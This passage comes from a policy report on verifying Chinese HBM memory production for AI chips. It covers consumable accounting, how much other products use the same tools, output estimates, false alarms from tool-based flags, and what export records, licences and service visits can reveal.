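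Suppliers hold stocks as well. Disco's *Business Risk Factors* describes a policy of building up strategic stocks of materials and components in case of shortages. A verifier who compared a supplier's raw materials with its deliveries would have to allow for these stocks. Customers may also order extra in case of shortages, so a sudden rise in consumable orders does not necessarily mean that their machines are busier.

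Reuse creates a different error by making purchases understate production. A plant could clean its carriers more gently and use each one fifteen times instead of ten, which would cut its orders by a third without any change in output. It could also have a contractor repolish worn silicon carriers. Low purchases would therefore not necessarily mean that the plant had done anything wrong.

Some production methods avoid the adhesive. The inorganic release layers described earlier need no organic adhesive, and stacking whole wafers removes the need for a carrier. For interposers, Lau and colleagues proposed attaching the chips to a full-thickness interposer wafer and then fixing a heat-spreading wafer to the backs of the chips. That wafer supports the interposer during thinning and stays in the finished product to carry heat away. A plant using this method buys no temporary adhesive but uses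 up one supporting wafer for each interposer wafer.

These alternatives could also help a packaging company that makes both interposers and HBM hide some of its HBM production. Suppose the company declares 5,000 interposer wafers a month and says it temporarily bonds each one twice, as in the conventional process. That would justify 118 litres of adhesive a month. If it actually uses a process that needs only one temporary bond, the interposers take 59 litres, and the remaining 59 litres are enough for 5,000 HBM wafers. The adhesive deliveries would match the declaration, so an inspector would have to watch the interposer line or check its debonding records to catch this.

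Verifiers outside the country would find it hard to track consumables bought from domestic suppliers. Chinese companies sell polishing slurries and plating additives, and China makes sulphur hexafluoride in bulk. Temporary adhesives are harder to make well because they have to form an even layer, survive processing and come off cleanly. But a government that needs only three litres of adhesive might be able to get it from a chemistry laboratory instead of a commercial supplier, although a poor batch could ruin scarce memory wafers.

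Secrecy is the main commercial objection to reporting deliveries, and it is a serious one for adhesive. A competitor that knew a memory company's recipe and knew that it bought 118 litres a month could work out the company's output to within about 10%. Delivery records that are more useful to an inspector would also do more damage if they leaked, so suppliers and customers would probably agree to report only to a body that could keep the figures confidential.

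### Which supplies to report

Temporary adhesives and their release materials are the best candidates for regular reporting. Suppliers could report the volume they deliver to each site, and the site could report its stock and the number of wafers it bonds. The reporting threshold would have to be low, perhaps one litre a year, because a ten-litre threshold would exempt the whole small programme.

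With access to the plant, an error of about 10% seems realistic. Suppose the inspector knows the volume dispensed per wafer to within 5%, the share lost to tests and repeated bonding to within 7%, and the change in stock to within 5% of consumption. If these errors are independent, the total error is √(5² + 7² + 5²), or about 10%. Without access, an error of a factor of two, as in the earlier calculation, is more realistic.

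A 10% error at a plant that bonds 10,000 wafers a month corresponds to 1,000 wafers, enough for about 33,000 stacks before losses. That is four times what the small programme needs, and even a 1% error would correspond to 3,300 stacks a month. Random errors partly cancel out over a year, but collecting data for longer would not help if a plant consistently overstated the adhesive used per wafer, because it could hide the same share of its wafers every month.

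Blank 300 mm glass carriers are also worth reporting, because they are easy to count and have few other uses. The number of wafers per carrier could easily vary between five and ten, so purchases alone would give output only to within a factor of two. Serial numbers and records of discarded carriers would narrow that range. Suppliers should probably also report copper additives for vias, but only as a sign that a site is filling vias, because the volume of additives is a poor guide to output.

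The other supplies are not worth a separate reporting system. Wheels and tapes can show that a plant is busier than its operator admits, and an inspector who is already there should look at the records for them. Gases, copper and slurries have too many other uses to justify the cost of collecting figures from every chip plant.

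## Legitimate demand for the same machines

An order for a bonder or a few litres of adhesive is suspicious only if the buyer has no ordinary use for it, so a verifier needs to know how much ordinary use there is. Worldwide, HBM probably uses more 300 mm wafers than image sensors do, but in China HBM is still a small part of the silicon that factories etch, thin and bond. Some of the companies best placed to stack memory also have a large lawful business in something else.

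### How much silicon other products use

Companies publish revenue and unit sales far more often than wafer counts, so a verifier has to estimate the wafers. The world buys roughly seven billion image sensors a year. If the average sensor covers 25 square millimetres and 80% of each wafer becomes saleable sensors, their makers need

7 billion × 25 mm² ÷ (70,700 mm² × 0.8) ≈ 3.1 million 300 mm wafers a year,

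or about 260,000 a month. Sensors stacked on a circuit wafer need a second wafer for each of these.

MEMS dies are much smaller. Thirty billion of them a year, at 2 square millimetres each, would fill about 200,000 wafers of 200 mm a month. Power devices use the most silicon. If silicon power devices bring in $25 billion a year and a 200 mm wafer yields $1,500 worth of them, their makers process the equivalent of 1.4 million such wafers a month. The sensor and MEMS figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the power figure by more.

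Most image sensors come from 300 mm plants, such as Sony's in Nagasaki and Kumamoto, Samsung's in South Korea, and those of SMIC, Nexchip and Wuhan Xinxin in China. MEMS plants, such as those of Bosch in Reutlingen and Sai Microelectronics in Beijing, mostly use smaller wafers. Infineon has 300 mm power-device lines in Dresden and Villach, and Hua Hong has one in Wuxi, but most of the world's power devices are still made on smaller wafers.

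The table estimates how many 300 mm wafers Chinese plants process each month. It assumes that China makes a quarter of the world's image sensors and a third of its power devices, and that a third of Chinese power-device silicon is on 300 mm wafers. The flash figure is for YMTC, the country's main producer, whose two existing plants make 200,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's premiere memory-maker YMTC plans two additional Wuhan fabs*. The DRAM and HBM figures come from *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), which forecasts that CXMT will have capacity for about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, nearly 30,000 of them for HBM.

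| Product | 300 mm wafers a month in China | Main machines shared with HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM (CXMT) | 320,000 | Grinders |
| Flash memory (YMTC) | 200,000 | Grinders |
| Power devices | 70,000 | Grinders, some deep etchers |
| Image sensors | 65,000 | Grinders, some deep etchers |
| MEMS | Very few | Deep etchers, usually for smaller wafers |
| HBM (CXMT) | 30,000 | |

HBM accounts for about 4% of these wafers. Its share would be lower if the table included processors and other logic chips, many of which also need thinning.

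HBM's share is rising quickly because the other markets are growing slowly. Image-sensor revenue grew by about 2% a year between 2020 and 2024, although forecasts for the rest of the decade are nearer 8%. CXMT's HBM capacity was about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and Wang and colleagues expect it to reach 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. By then HBM could well use more 300 mm wafers in China than image sensors do.

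### How much HBM China makes

In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula estimated that Chinese companies would produce about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, enough for some 600,000 AI chips. They assumed eight stacks per chip and that 70% of the packaged chips would work. Their arithmetic makes sense only if "dies" means stacks:

7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 610,000 chips.

If they had meant single dies, with eight in each stack, the same supply would be enough for only about 77,000 chips.

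Seven million stacks of eight core dies contain 56 million core dies. With 500 good dies on each wafer, that would take about 9,300 wafers a month. But an HBM3 die of roughly 11 by 11 mm fits only about 520 times on a 300 mm wafer, so 500 good ones would mean that 96% of them worked. Wang and colleagues model CXMT's yield at 35% for the dies and 70% for the stacking. On those figures, a wafer produces

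520 × 0.35 × 0.7 ÷ 8 ≈ 16 working stacks,

and 7 million stacks would take about 36,000 wafers a month. The dies might also be larger. Tom's Hardware describes HBM3 dies as three or four times the size of ordinary DRAM dies, which would leave room for far fewer than 520, but a die that large would be hard to fit within the outline of an HBM stack.

Other estimates vary widely. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis, which also published the article by Wang and colleagues, forecast that CXMT would make 2 million stacks in 2026, according to The Decoder. At the other extreme, Wccftech cites a report by the Korean outlet MK that CXMT planned to use a fifth of its production, about 60,000 wafers, for HBM3. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that CXMT and Wuhan Xinxin together would supply enough HBM for about 240,000 Huawei chips with four stacks each. It assumes that Huawei gets three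 quarters of CXMT's output and all of Wuhan Xinxin's, which it models as a tenth of CXMT's.

The table converts all of these to stacks and wafers at 16 stacks per wafer. It treats the 60,000 wafers as a monthly rate for the whole year, and it leaves out stacks lost when Huawei packages its chips.

| Estimate | Stacks in 2026 | Average wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| MK, cited by Wccftech | 11.5 million | 60,000 |
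| Grunewald and Akula | 7 million | 36,000 |
| SemiAnalysis in 2025, cited by The Decoder | 2 million | 10,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, with a five-month delay | 1.7 million | 9,000 |
| Epoch AI | 1.2 million | 6,500 |

Timing may explain much of the spread between the estimates. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of the year, and that it takes five months to get from starting a wafer to finishing the AI chip. These two assumptions cut its estimate for 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. A full year at 30,000 wafers a month would yield 5.8 million stacks, not far from Grunewald and Akula's figure.

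Reports from later in the year support the lower estimates. In May, China Electronics News wrote that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2027. In June, Wang and colleagues thought the company might skip HBM3 for HBM3E. By September, CXMT had started trial production of HBM3E, and the chip designers T-Head and Cambricon were testing samples, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. The limited production planned for the end of the year would add little to the 2026 total. Chinese output in 2026 was therefore probably below 2 million stacks and may not have reached 1 million.

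Other Chinese companies were further behind. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) placed both CXMT and the smaller memory maker JHICC in the early stages of verification in January, with JHICC working on the much older HBM2.

Low yields make an HBM line easier to detect, because a plant etches, grinds and bonds whole wafers whether or not the dies on them work. At SK Hynix's yield of about 70%, a plant would need roughly a third as many wafers as a beginner to make the same number of stacks. A verifier who used SK Hynix's yields to estimate how many machines a beginner needs for a suspected number of stacks would therefore look for a much smaller line than the beginner's real one.

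Even a perfect count of HBM would miss many AI chips, because they use other memory that is made without the stacking machines. Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 use a slower type of DRAM, similar to the memory in phones.

### What an HBM line adds to tool orders

CXMT's HBM expansion in 2026 is about 25,000 wafers a month. At the machine speeds used earlier, that requires about seven chambers for cutting vias, three grinders and two laser debonders. The company's other new capacity that year, about 60,000 wafers a month of ordinary DRAM, needs another seven grinders but no via chambers or debonders. YMTC plans three new plants, each of which would process 100,000 wafers a month and need about eleven grinders.

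A verifier who saw only the grinder orders would therefore have little chance of noticing the three grinders for HBM. The via chambers and debonders stand out much more. An image-sensor plant adding capacity for 25,000 wafers a month would order about the same number of grinders, but no debonders. A power-device plant's order would include back-metal equipment, and many of its machines would be for 200 mm wafers.

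The timing of orders can also help distinguish HBM production from other uses. A new sensor or power-chip plant has to buy lithography machines, furnaces and the other machines needed to process wafers, and buys thinning equipment at the same time or somewhat later. When a DRAM plant converts to HBM, it orders the extra machines HBM requires but few or no lithography machines. This pattern is hard to see at a company that is also expanding. CXMT has three plants and is building more, which could double its capacity to over 600,000 wafers a month, according to reports cited by TrendForce. Its orders for lithography machines and HBM equipment would arrive together.

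Stockpiling makes the timing of orders an even less reliable sign, because a buyer that stockpiles can add an HBM line in a year when it orders nothing. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis that found CXMT had probably already bought enough equipment for its HBM production through 2026 or 2027.

New lawful products will also need the same machines. Huawei has begun stacking two layers of logic in its phone processors, which nobody would need to declare as AI memory. Epoch AI lists via etching, thinning and temporary bonding among the steps in this kind of stacking. It uses an earlier Huawei phone die of 137 square millimetres as an example and calculates that about half of the two-layer stacks would work. On those figures, 30 million phones a year would take about 11,000 wafers a month for each layer, which is more than a third of CXMT's planned HBM capacity at the end of 2026.

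### Wuhan Xinxin

Wuhan Xinxin (XMC) shows how closely sensor work and memory stacking can overlap. It makes flash memory, image sensors and logic chips for other companies on 300 mm wafers. According to TrendForce's *XMC Initiates IPO Plan, Potentially Becoming China’s First HBM Foundry* (2024), it announced its own wafer-stacking method in 2018, has since stacked three wafers, and has used the technology in image sensors. XMC therefore had a good reason to own bonders and thinning equipment before anyone connected it with AI memory.

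In March 2024, Wuhan Xinxin (XMC) issued a tender for an HBM line, the South China Morning Post reported. According to TrendForce, the project involves 16 sets of equipment and a capacity of more than 3,000 wafers a month. Corporate records cited by TechNode (2024) indicate that construction of a factory with that capacity began in February.

A line of sixteen machines is easy to overlook in a large plant, and a single etching chamber could cut the vias for 3,000 wafers a month. Yet with 16 working stacks from each wafer, the line would produce 48,000 stacks a month, enough for 6,000 AI chips with eight stacks each. It would take five days to make the 8,000 stacks for the small secret programme discussed earlier. A public tender revealed this project, but an undeclared programme would not issue one.

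The tender describes making HBM by stacking several wafers. If this means permanently bonding whole wafers, a search for debonders could miss the sensor maker with the most relevant experience.

Regular deliveries of DRAM wafers to a sensor plant would be much stronger evidence of AI-memory production than another bonder. TrendForce's list of what Wuhan Xinxin made for customers in 2024 did not include DRAM, so the memory layers would have to come from another plant unless the company had learned to make them.

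The company's other plans give it further reasons to buy stacking equipment. In September 2026, DigiTimes reported that the company aimed to quadruple its capacity over ten years, with a focus on stacked chips and chips that use light to carry data. YMTC, which held 68.2% of the company, agreed in June to sell a 39% stake to a local state fund and give up control, according to Caixin's *Chipmaker YMTC Cedes Control of Foundry Unit Ahead of Mega IPO* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the HBM project drew on YMTC's bonding technology, so a verifier who grouped plants by owner would now put the two companies in separate groups, even though they share a bonding method.

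### CXMT and its neighbours

CXMT's lawful business is ordinary DRAM, which brought in about 99% of its revenue in 2025. Wang and colleagues found that its share-sale prospectus does not mention HBM, although the company's work on HBM was widely reported. Investors were entitled to judge the company on the prospectus, but it would be almost useless to a verifier as a declaration.

Comparing the number of wafers CXMT processes with the amount of memory it ships might reveal more. If CXMT moved 30,000 of its 350,000 wafers to HBM, it would ship about 9% less ordinary memory than its wafer count suggested. An outsider could not rely on a difference that small, because uncertainty about the yield of ordinary memory could account for most of it. China Electronics News put the yield on one of CXMT's main processes at 80%, while Wang and colleagues say only that they suspect its yield is below the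 85% to 90% of a mature line.

Making HBM when ordinary DRAM would earn more is a more unusual clue. In 2026 ordinary DRAM earned CXMT much higher margins than HBM would have, and a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. A company interested only in immediate profit would have kept its wafers for ordinary DRAM, but Wang and colleagues expect government influence to push more of CXMT's wafers into HBM. A memory maker that turns away profitable DRAM orders during a shortage must have another motive, though it could be a long-term plan to compete with SK Hynix.

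CXMT's machines may be in another company's name. Two packaging and testing companies, Peyton and Xinfeng, operate beside its plant in Hefei, and Xinfeng gets over 99% of its revenue from CXMT. A temporary bonder delivered to Xinfeng would almost certainly be for CXMT's wafers. CXMT's parent company has also planned a $2.4 billion HBM packaging plant in Shanghai that would handle 30,000 units a month, according to 3DTested's *Chinese memory maker gets $2.4 billion to build HBM for AI processors*, which cites Bloomberg. If the units are wafers, this matches the HBM capacity that Wang and colleagues expect at the end of 2026. If they are finished stacks, the plant would supply fewer than 4,000 AI chips a month, which seems far too few for a $2.4 billion investment.

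### Packaging companies with many customers

A packaging company is harder to assess than a chipmaker because it works on other companies' wafers. Tongfu Microelectronics, one of the largest in China, helped CXMT develop HBM samples, according to a Reuters report cited by TechNode. Shilov's *Third Chinese company begins HBM memory production for AI processors* notes that Tongfu also packages AMD's processors for personal computers.

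*The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026) reports that Tongfu and a Chinese state fund bought 85% of AMD's packaging plants in Suzhou and Penang in 2016. AMD bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint venture in the first nine months of 2025, 25% more than a year earlier. The plants may use AMD's packaging technology for any customer, and a Chinese regulatory filing lists Huawei's chip-design subsidiary as an important customer.

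AMD could confirm its own orders, so a verifier could account for that work without relying on Tongfu. Packaging ordinary processors would explain grinders, saws and testers, but rarely a reveal etcher or a debonder, however large the orders were. The rest of Tongfu's business is less transparent. Wilcox reports that the company declined to tell investors whether the Penang plant directly packages Huawei's AI chips.

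A company's publicity can raise a false alarm about HBM production. JCET, another large Chinese packaging company, presented an HBM3E package design at a trade show in 2026 but lacked the means to manufacture it, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. A search for companies that advertise HBM would have listed JCET ahead of more capable companies that had said nothing about it.

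Specialist sensor packagers have deep etchers, grinders and glass wafers but no interest in AI memory. Companies such as China Wafer Level CSP in Suzhou etch vias through finished camera wafers, some of them 300 mm across, and permanently attach a glass cover. A sample wafer would usually distinguish their work from AI-memory production, because their vias are much wider.

### False alarms from each tool

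The number of false alarms depends on how many plants of each kind own a given machine, and nobody has published those counts. The next table therefore uses an imaginary country with 100 plants, based on the uses described in this and earlier sections. Two of the plants secretly make HBM. One stacks separate dies in the usual way, and the other bonds whole wafers. The other 98 plants are lawful: 25 make MEMS, 30 make power devices, 15 make or package image sensors, 8 make ordinary DRAM or flash, 12 do advanced packaging and 8 are research centres.

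| Rule: flag every plant with a ... | MEMS | Power | Sensors | DRAM and flash | Packaging | Research | False alarms | HBM plants found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep silicon etcher of any size | 25 | 15 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 67 | 2 |
| Deep silicon etcher for 300 mm wafers | 0 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 26 | 2 |
| Grinder for 300 mm wafers | 0 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 46 | 2 |
| Permanent bonder for 300 mm wafers | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 22 | 1 |
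| Temporary bonder and debonder for 300 mm wafers | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Reveal etcher with endpoint detection for 300 mm wafers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 11 | 1 |

Checking wafer size removes more than half of the etcher rule's false alarms without reducing detection, since both HBM plants use 300 mm wafers. The reveal-etcher rule has the lowest false-alarm rate, flagging 11 of the 98 lawful plants. Even so, 11 of the 12 plants it flags are lawful, and it misses the HBM plant that bonds whole wafers.

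The sources of the false alarms matter more than the exact counts. Many false alarms under the etcher and grinder rules come from plants that make sensors or power devices, and these plants can usually prove what they make. The temporary-bonder and reveal-etcher rules flag fewer plants, but each alarm takes longer to resolve. Most of their false alarms come from packaging companies and research centres.

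How often a flag is correct also depends on the number of HBM plants. If the country had ten secret HBM plants that stacked dies in the usual way, and the same 98 lawful plants, the reveal-etcher rule would flag 21 plants, nearly half of them correctly, even though the machine would be no more specific to HBM than before. As China's HBM industry grows, a reveal etcher there will become better evidence of HBM production, but much of that production may be lawful and declared.

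### What a declared product line should be able to show

A flagged plant should be able to show at a reasonable cost that it isn't making AI memory, or its government will soon stop cooperating. Some plants could do this without disclosing a circuit design. A MEMS plant with only 200 mm equipment could provide a list of its machines, and a power-device plant could show a finished wafer with metal across its back and test results at the voltages its products must withstand.

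An image-sensor plant could show sample wafers and the names of its customers. On the assumptions used above, 20,000 wafers a month yield about 45 million sensors, and phone makers would know whether they had received them. This evidence would confirm that the declared business exists but would not rule out other work, because DRAM wafers brought in from another company would not appear in the sensor count.

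The verifier therefore needs a third figure, the number of wafers that passed through the shared machines. If the plant started 20,000 sensor wafers and its grinders ran 20,400 times, repeated work and test wafers could easily explain the difference. If the grinders ran 26,000 times, the plant's operator should be able to say whose wafers the others were. The comparison would not reliably catch 500 extra wafers, the number the small programme would need at CXMT's yields. A line like the one in Wuhan Xinxin's tender would add 3,000 runs a month, or 15% of the sensor plant's total, which would be much harder to explain as repeated work and test wafers.

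Packaging companies should be able to produce the same figures for each customer, along with the customer's confirmation of what it sent and received. This confirmation is most credible when the customer is abroad and publishes audited accounts, as AMD does. A domestic customer under the same government's control could confirm whatever the government wanted, so for those orders the verifier would have to examine the wafers, ideally just after the reveal etch.

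Research centres are the hardest case because they have good reasons to change products every week and to keep odd wafers for years. Their output is small, so capping monthly wafer runs might be more practical than accounting for every project. The cap would have to be low, because at CXMT's yields a centre that processed only 50 HBM wafers a month would finish 8,000 stacks in ten months.

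## What purchase records, licences and inspections can show

A verifier learns about machines mostly from records kept for other purposes. Customs officers classify machines to set the duty, companies publish accounts for investors, and suppliers log faults so they can repair them. Public records seldom show more than that certain machines entered a country. Suppliers' service files are more informative, but outsiders usually have no right to see them.

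The table starts with the records that are easiest to get.

| Source | Who has the machine | What the buyer wanted it for | What it does now | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs statistics | Country only | Almost nothing | Nothing | Broad codes, domestic machines |
| Accounts and tenders | Large buyers | Sometimes | Little | Small or private purchases |
| Export licences and end-use statements | Named buyer and model | The buyer's claim | Nothing after delivery | Unlisted machines, false claims |
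| Installation and service records | Exact site and configuration | Some | Up to the last visit | Resale, owners who do their own repairs |
| Machine logs | Little, unless tied to a serial number | Some | A great deal | Deleted or edited files |
| Visits and wafer samples | Whatever is on site | A good deal | On the day of the visit | Timing, undeclared sites |

### Customs statistics, accounts and tenders

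Customs offices around the world classify goods with the same six-digit codes. One of these, 8486.20, covers most of the machines that turn wafers into chips, so it doesn't distinguish a via etcher from a lithography machine. China's longer codes separate plasma etchers from furnaces and deposition machines, but not via etchers from other plasma etchers. Temporary bonders have no code of their own.

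China also publishes imports by the province where the importer is registered. Anhui's figures could include HBM equipment for CXMT, which is based there, but also machines for Nexchip, which makes image sensors in the same city. They would miss machines imported for either company by a trading company registered in Shanghai.

A tool's country of origin can also mislead, because American toolmakers sell some equipment from factories abroad, and those sales don't appear in American export records. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) reported in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that Lam Research could lawfully sell Chinese chipmakers an etch chamber from its Malaysian factory that it could not ship from the United States. Applied Materials and KLA had similar arrangements in Singapore.

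Company accounts sometimes identify the buyer. Patel and colleagues put Applied Materials' sales to CXMT at more than $3 billion in total. They also quote Lam's finance chief, who told investors that the company's flash-memory customer in China, evidently YMTC, had been strong in 2022 and "went away" in 2023 after new export rules. Changes of that size show up clearly in accounts, but a small HBM line would not. Patel and colleagues estimate that a network of chip plants linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024. If one etcher, reveal etcher, grinder, bonder and debonder cost $20 million together, they would account for less than 0.3% of that spending.

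Tenders, such as the one for Wuhan Xinxin's HBM line, are more specific. But they show what a company planned to buy, which may differ from what arrived, and a company that wants to hide a purchase can order privately.

Stockpiling makes all of these records less useful. If CXMT's stock of HBM equipment lasts through 2026 or 2027, as the analysis cited earlier suggests, a verifier who began collecting data in early 2027 could see its HBM line grow but find no equipment purchases. Patel and colleagues found that suppliers' sales to China surged once customers realised they could get round the export rules and expected the gaps to close. A useful purchase history would have to go back to at least 2022, when the United States introduced those rules.

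### How the December 2024 rule sorts machines

An export licence links a specific tool model to a named buyer and a stated purpose, which no customs table does. The via-etcher and reveal-etcher definitions in earlier sections come from the American rule of December 2024, which is the most complete practical test of tool-based controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security divided the more sensitive machines into two tiers. It put machines that it considered exclusive to advanced chips, or designed specifically for them, in entry 3B001, and most of these need a licence for any buyer in China. It put machines that help to make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses in older ones in entries 3B993 and 3B994. Whether these need a licence depends on who is buying and what the buyer will make. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank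 CSIS, calls this second group "node-agnostic" and traces the two-tier design to the first controls of October 2022.

Via etchers and reveal etchers are in the strict tier, so there should be a licence application for any legal sale to China. The DRAM etchers that cut deep, narrow holes for memory cells are in the second tier.

The second tier also closes part of a gap in the first. An etcher redesigned with nineteen temperature zones to avoid the strict tier would still fall under 3B993, which covers etchers with as few as ten zones and with slower gas valves. The etcher would then need a licence only if the buyer or purpose is restricted.

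For memory, the restricted purpose is making "advanced-node" DRAM, and the history of that definition is a cautionary example for treaty drafters. The 2022 version set the limit at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres, half-pitch being a measure of how closely a chip's features are packed. That covered CXMT's process. The 2023 rules changed how half-pitch is calculated, and according to Patel and colleagues, CXMT's process was then no longer covered, though the process itself had not changed. CXMT also renamed the process from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19.

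The 2024 rule dropped half-pitch. DRAM now counts as advanced if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if it stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre of the stack's footprint. The second test catches HBM whatever process the maker uses. An HBM3 die of about 11 by 11 mm that holds 16 gigabits has a density of

16 ÷ 121 ≈ 0.13 gigabits per square millimetre.

A stack of two such dies reaches 0.26 and a stack of three reaches 0.40, so any normal HBM stack is well over the limit. But the test applies to the finished stack, so a DRAM plant that sends its wafers elsewhere for stacking could argue that it makes nothing advanced, as long as its memory cells are large enough.

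### Temporary bonders and foreign suppliers

None of the equipment entries printed in the rule names temporary bonders or debonders. The word "bonder" appears only in reference to machines that attach individual chips, leads or tapes. The nearest match is the thin-wafer entry described in the section on grinders, which covers work on the back of a wafer "and the subsequent separation thereof". "Separation" more naturally means cutting the wafer into dies, though a lawyer might argue that it includes taking the wafer off its carrier. Even under that reading, the entry requires no licence for an ordinary Chinese buyer.

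A debonder is one of the better pieces of evidence for HBM production, but it can reach a Chinese plant without anyone applying for an American licence, unless the buyer or the intended use is restricted. Even then there may be no application, because the main suppliers are not American.

The rule does apply to foreign machines if their makers used certain American technology, or if the machines contain a chip from a plant equipped with American machines. Nearly every chip plant has some, so the bureau tells exporters to presume that the rule covers any listed machine containing even one chip. CSIS points out that this could include practically any chipmaking machine, even one built in China from Chinese chips. Washington does not expect Chinese companies in China to obey, but the rule is effective with American and allied companies, which have more to lose from breaking it.

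Most of the relevant allied companies are exempt, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists 33 countries whose exporters generally need no American licence under these provisions unless they have a Chinese parent company. The list includes Japan, Germany, Austria and the Netherlands, but not South Korea or Taiwan. Disco and Tokyo Electron can therefore ship from Japan under Japanese rules alone, and SUSS and EV Group can likewise ship from Germany and Austria under the rules that apply there. The exemption depends on where the machine is shipped from, so Tokyo Electron would need an American licence to send a machine covered by 3B993 from a warehouse in Malaysia to one of the Chinese chipmakers that the rule singles out.

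The best licence files on grinders and bonders, if any exist, are therefore in Tokyo, Berlin and Vienna. Those governments may not have asked the same questions. For a general-purpose grinder, the restrictions that matter are those on particular buyers and purposes. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that Japan and the Netherlands had broadly matched the American list of machines barred from the whole of China, but not the American restrictions on buyers and purposes.

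### Changes up to December 2026

The latest American rule does little to help anyone track chipmaking equipment. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and its main purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using restricted AI chips remotely through data centres in third countries. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists four changes, none of which alters the entries for chipmaking equipment. The new data-centre control also does not cover HBM sold on its own.

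One of the four may still produce useful records. Packaging companies that handle advanced processors must already presume that these are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the bureau has not approved the chip's designer. Better records on the processors would help a verifier estimate how much HBM a packaging plant should be receiving.

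Congress is considering a much broader measure, the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales to China of immersion lithography machines, the most capable kind below EUV, and support for machines already delivered. Allies would have 150 days to align their own controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Dutch government objected to the bill's reach over ASML. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, later called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner raised serious concerns, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). People's Daily Online is a Chinese state outlet with an obvious interest in the dispute, but the Dutch objections it describes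 fit the other two reports. As of 4 December, the act was still a proposal.

The dispute over what allies may export is about lithography, but it also affects HBM tools. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could rely on Japanese, German and Austrian sales records only if those three governments agreed to supply them, and allies who resent being told what to export may demand a lot in return for their companies' customer records.

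### What happened to end-use statements

An end-use statement is the buyer's written account of where it will install a machine and what it will use the machine to make. It is the only one of these records that directly describes the machine's purpose, but also the easiest to falsify.

Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei, YMTC and other Chinese companies had used shell companies and partner firms to deceive exporters and keep buying American equipment and components. The bureau has only a few hundred people to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it depends on exporters to notice the deception. The 2024 rule gave them eight new warning signs. One is an order for a machine that suppliers normally install themselves, placed by a distributor with no factory. Another is a new customer whose senior engineers also work for a restricted company, and a third is a new customer asking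 for an item designed for a buyer that is now restricted. These are sensible signatures in the sense used here, but they depend on salespeople who work on commission to act on them.

A buyer can also mislead while giving the correct address. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC plants with an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One was on the American list of restricted buyers and worked on advanced processors. The other declared only older processes and could import machines much more freely. They also found Pengjin, an unrestricted start-up, building a plant across the street from PXW, a restricted maker of advanced chips. They conclude that regulators should treat all Chinese plants as interchangeable and assume that nobody can control how a machine is used once it is in the country.

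That goes further than their evidence. Satellite photographs and company records establish that the neighbours could easily share machines, but not that wafers crossed the bridge. For that, the article relies largely on asking readers whether they believe otherwise. It also argues openly for tighter controls. Still, a verifier would be foolish to assume that the bridge was unused, and the bureau evidently agreed. Five weeks after the article appeared, the new rule required exporters to treat physically connected buildings as a single plant unless they could show that the one they were supplying made no advanced chips.

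Moving wafers across Pengjin's street, or on a trolley, is enough to defeat that test. Chip plants usually carry wafers in sealed boxes of 25, so the 240 wafers that the small HBM programme needs would fit into ten boxes.

Warehouses create a similar problem. Patel and colleagues report that buyers can have machines delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any plant. The rule requires a licence for an "in-country transfer", which means a change of user or purpose after the machine has arrived. Moving a machine from a warehouse to the plant that was always going to use it does not count. Lawful and unlawful moves look the same from outside, and can be told apart only by the paperwork from the time of export.

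### Installation reports and service visits

The supplier's engineers usually learn where a machine actually went, because they install, calibrate and repair it there. Their files contain serial numbers, options and software versions, which would show many details that the product name doesn't, such as whether an etcher takes 300 mm wafers or has an endpoint system for revealing vias.

The 2024 rule contains a small working model of how a regulator could use such files. It allows exporters to sell less sensitive equipment to certain restricted plants that do not currently make advanced chips. The exporter has to:

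- notify the bureau 45 days before shipping, with the buyer's address, the price and a description of the machine
- report the installation within 30 days
- confirm every year that nobody is using the machine for advanced chips
- tell the bureau within one business day of learning that its use has changed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the scheme to produce 306 installation reports and 102 confirmations a year, few enough for a small office to read them all. Only one company qualified at the start. The scheme excludes every machine in the two sensitive tiers, so nobody has tried it on via etchers. The yearly confirmation comes from the seller, who may know only what the customer chooses to show.

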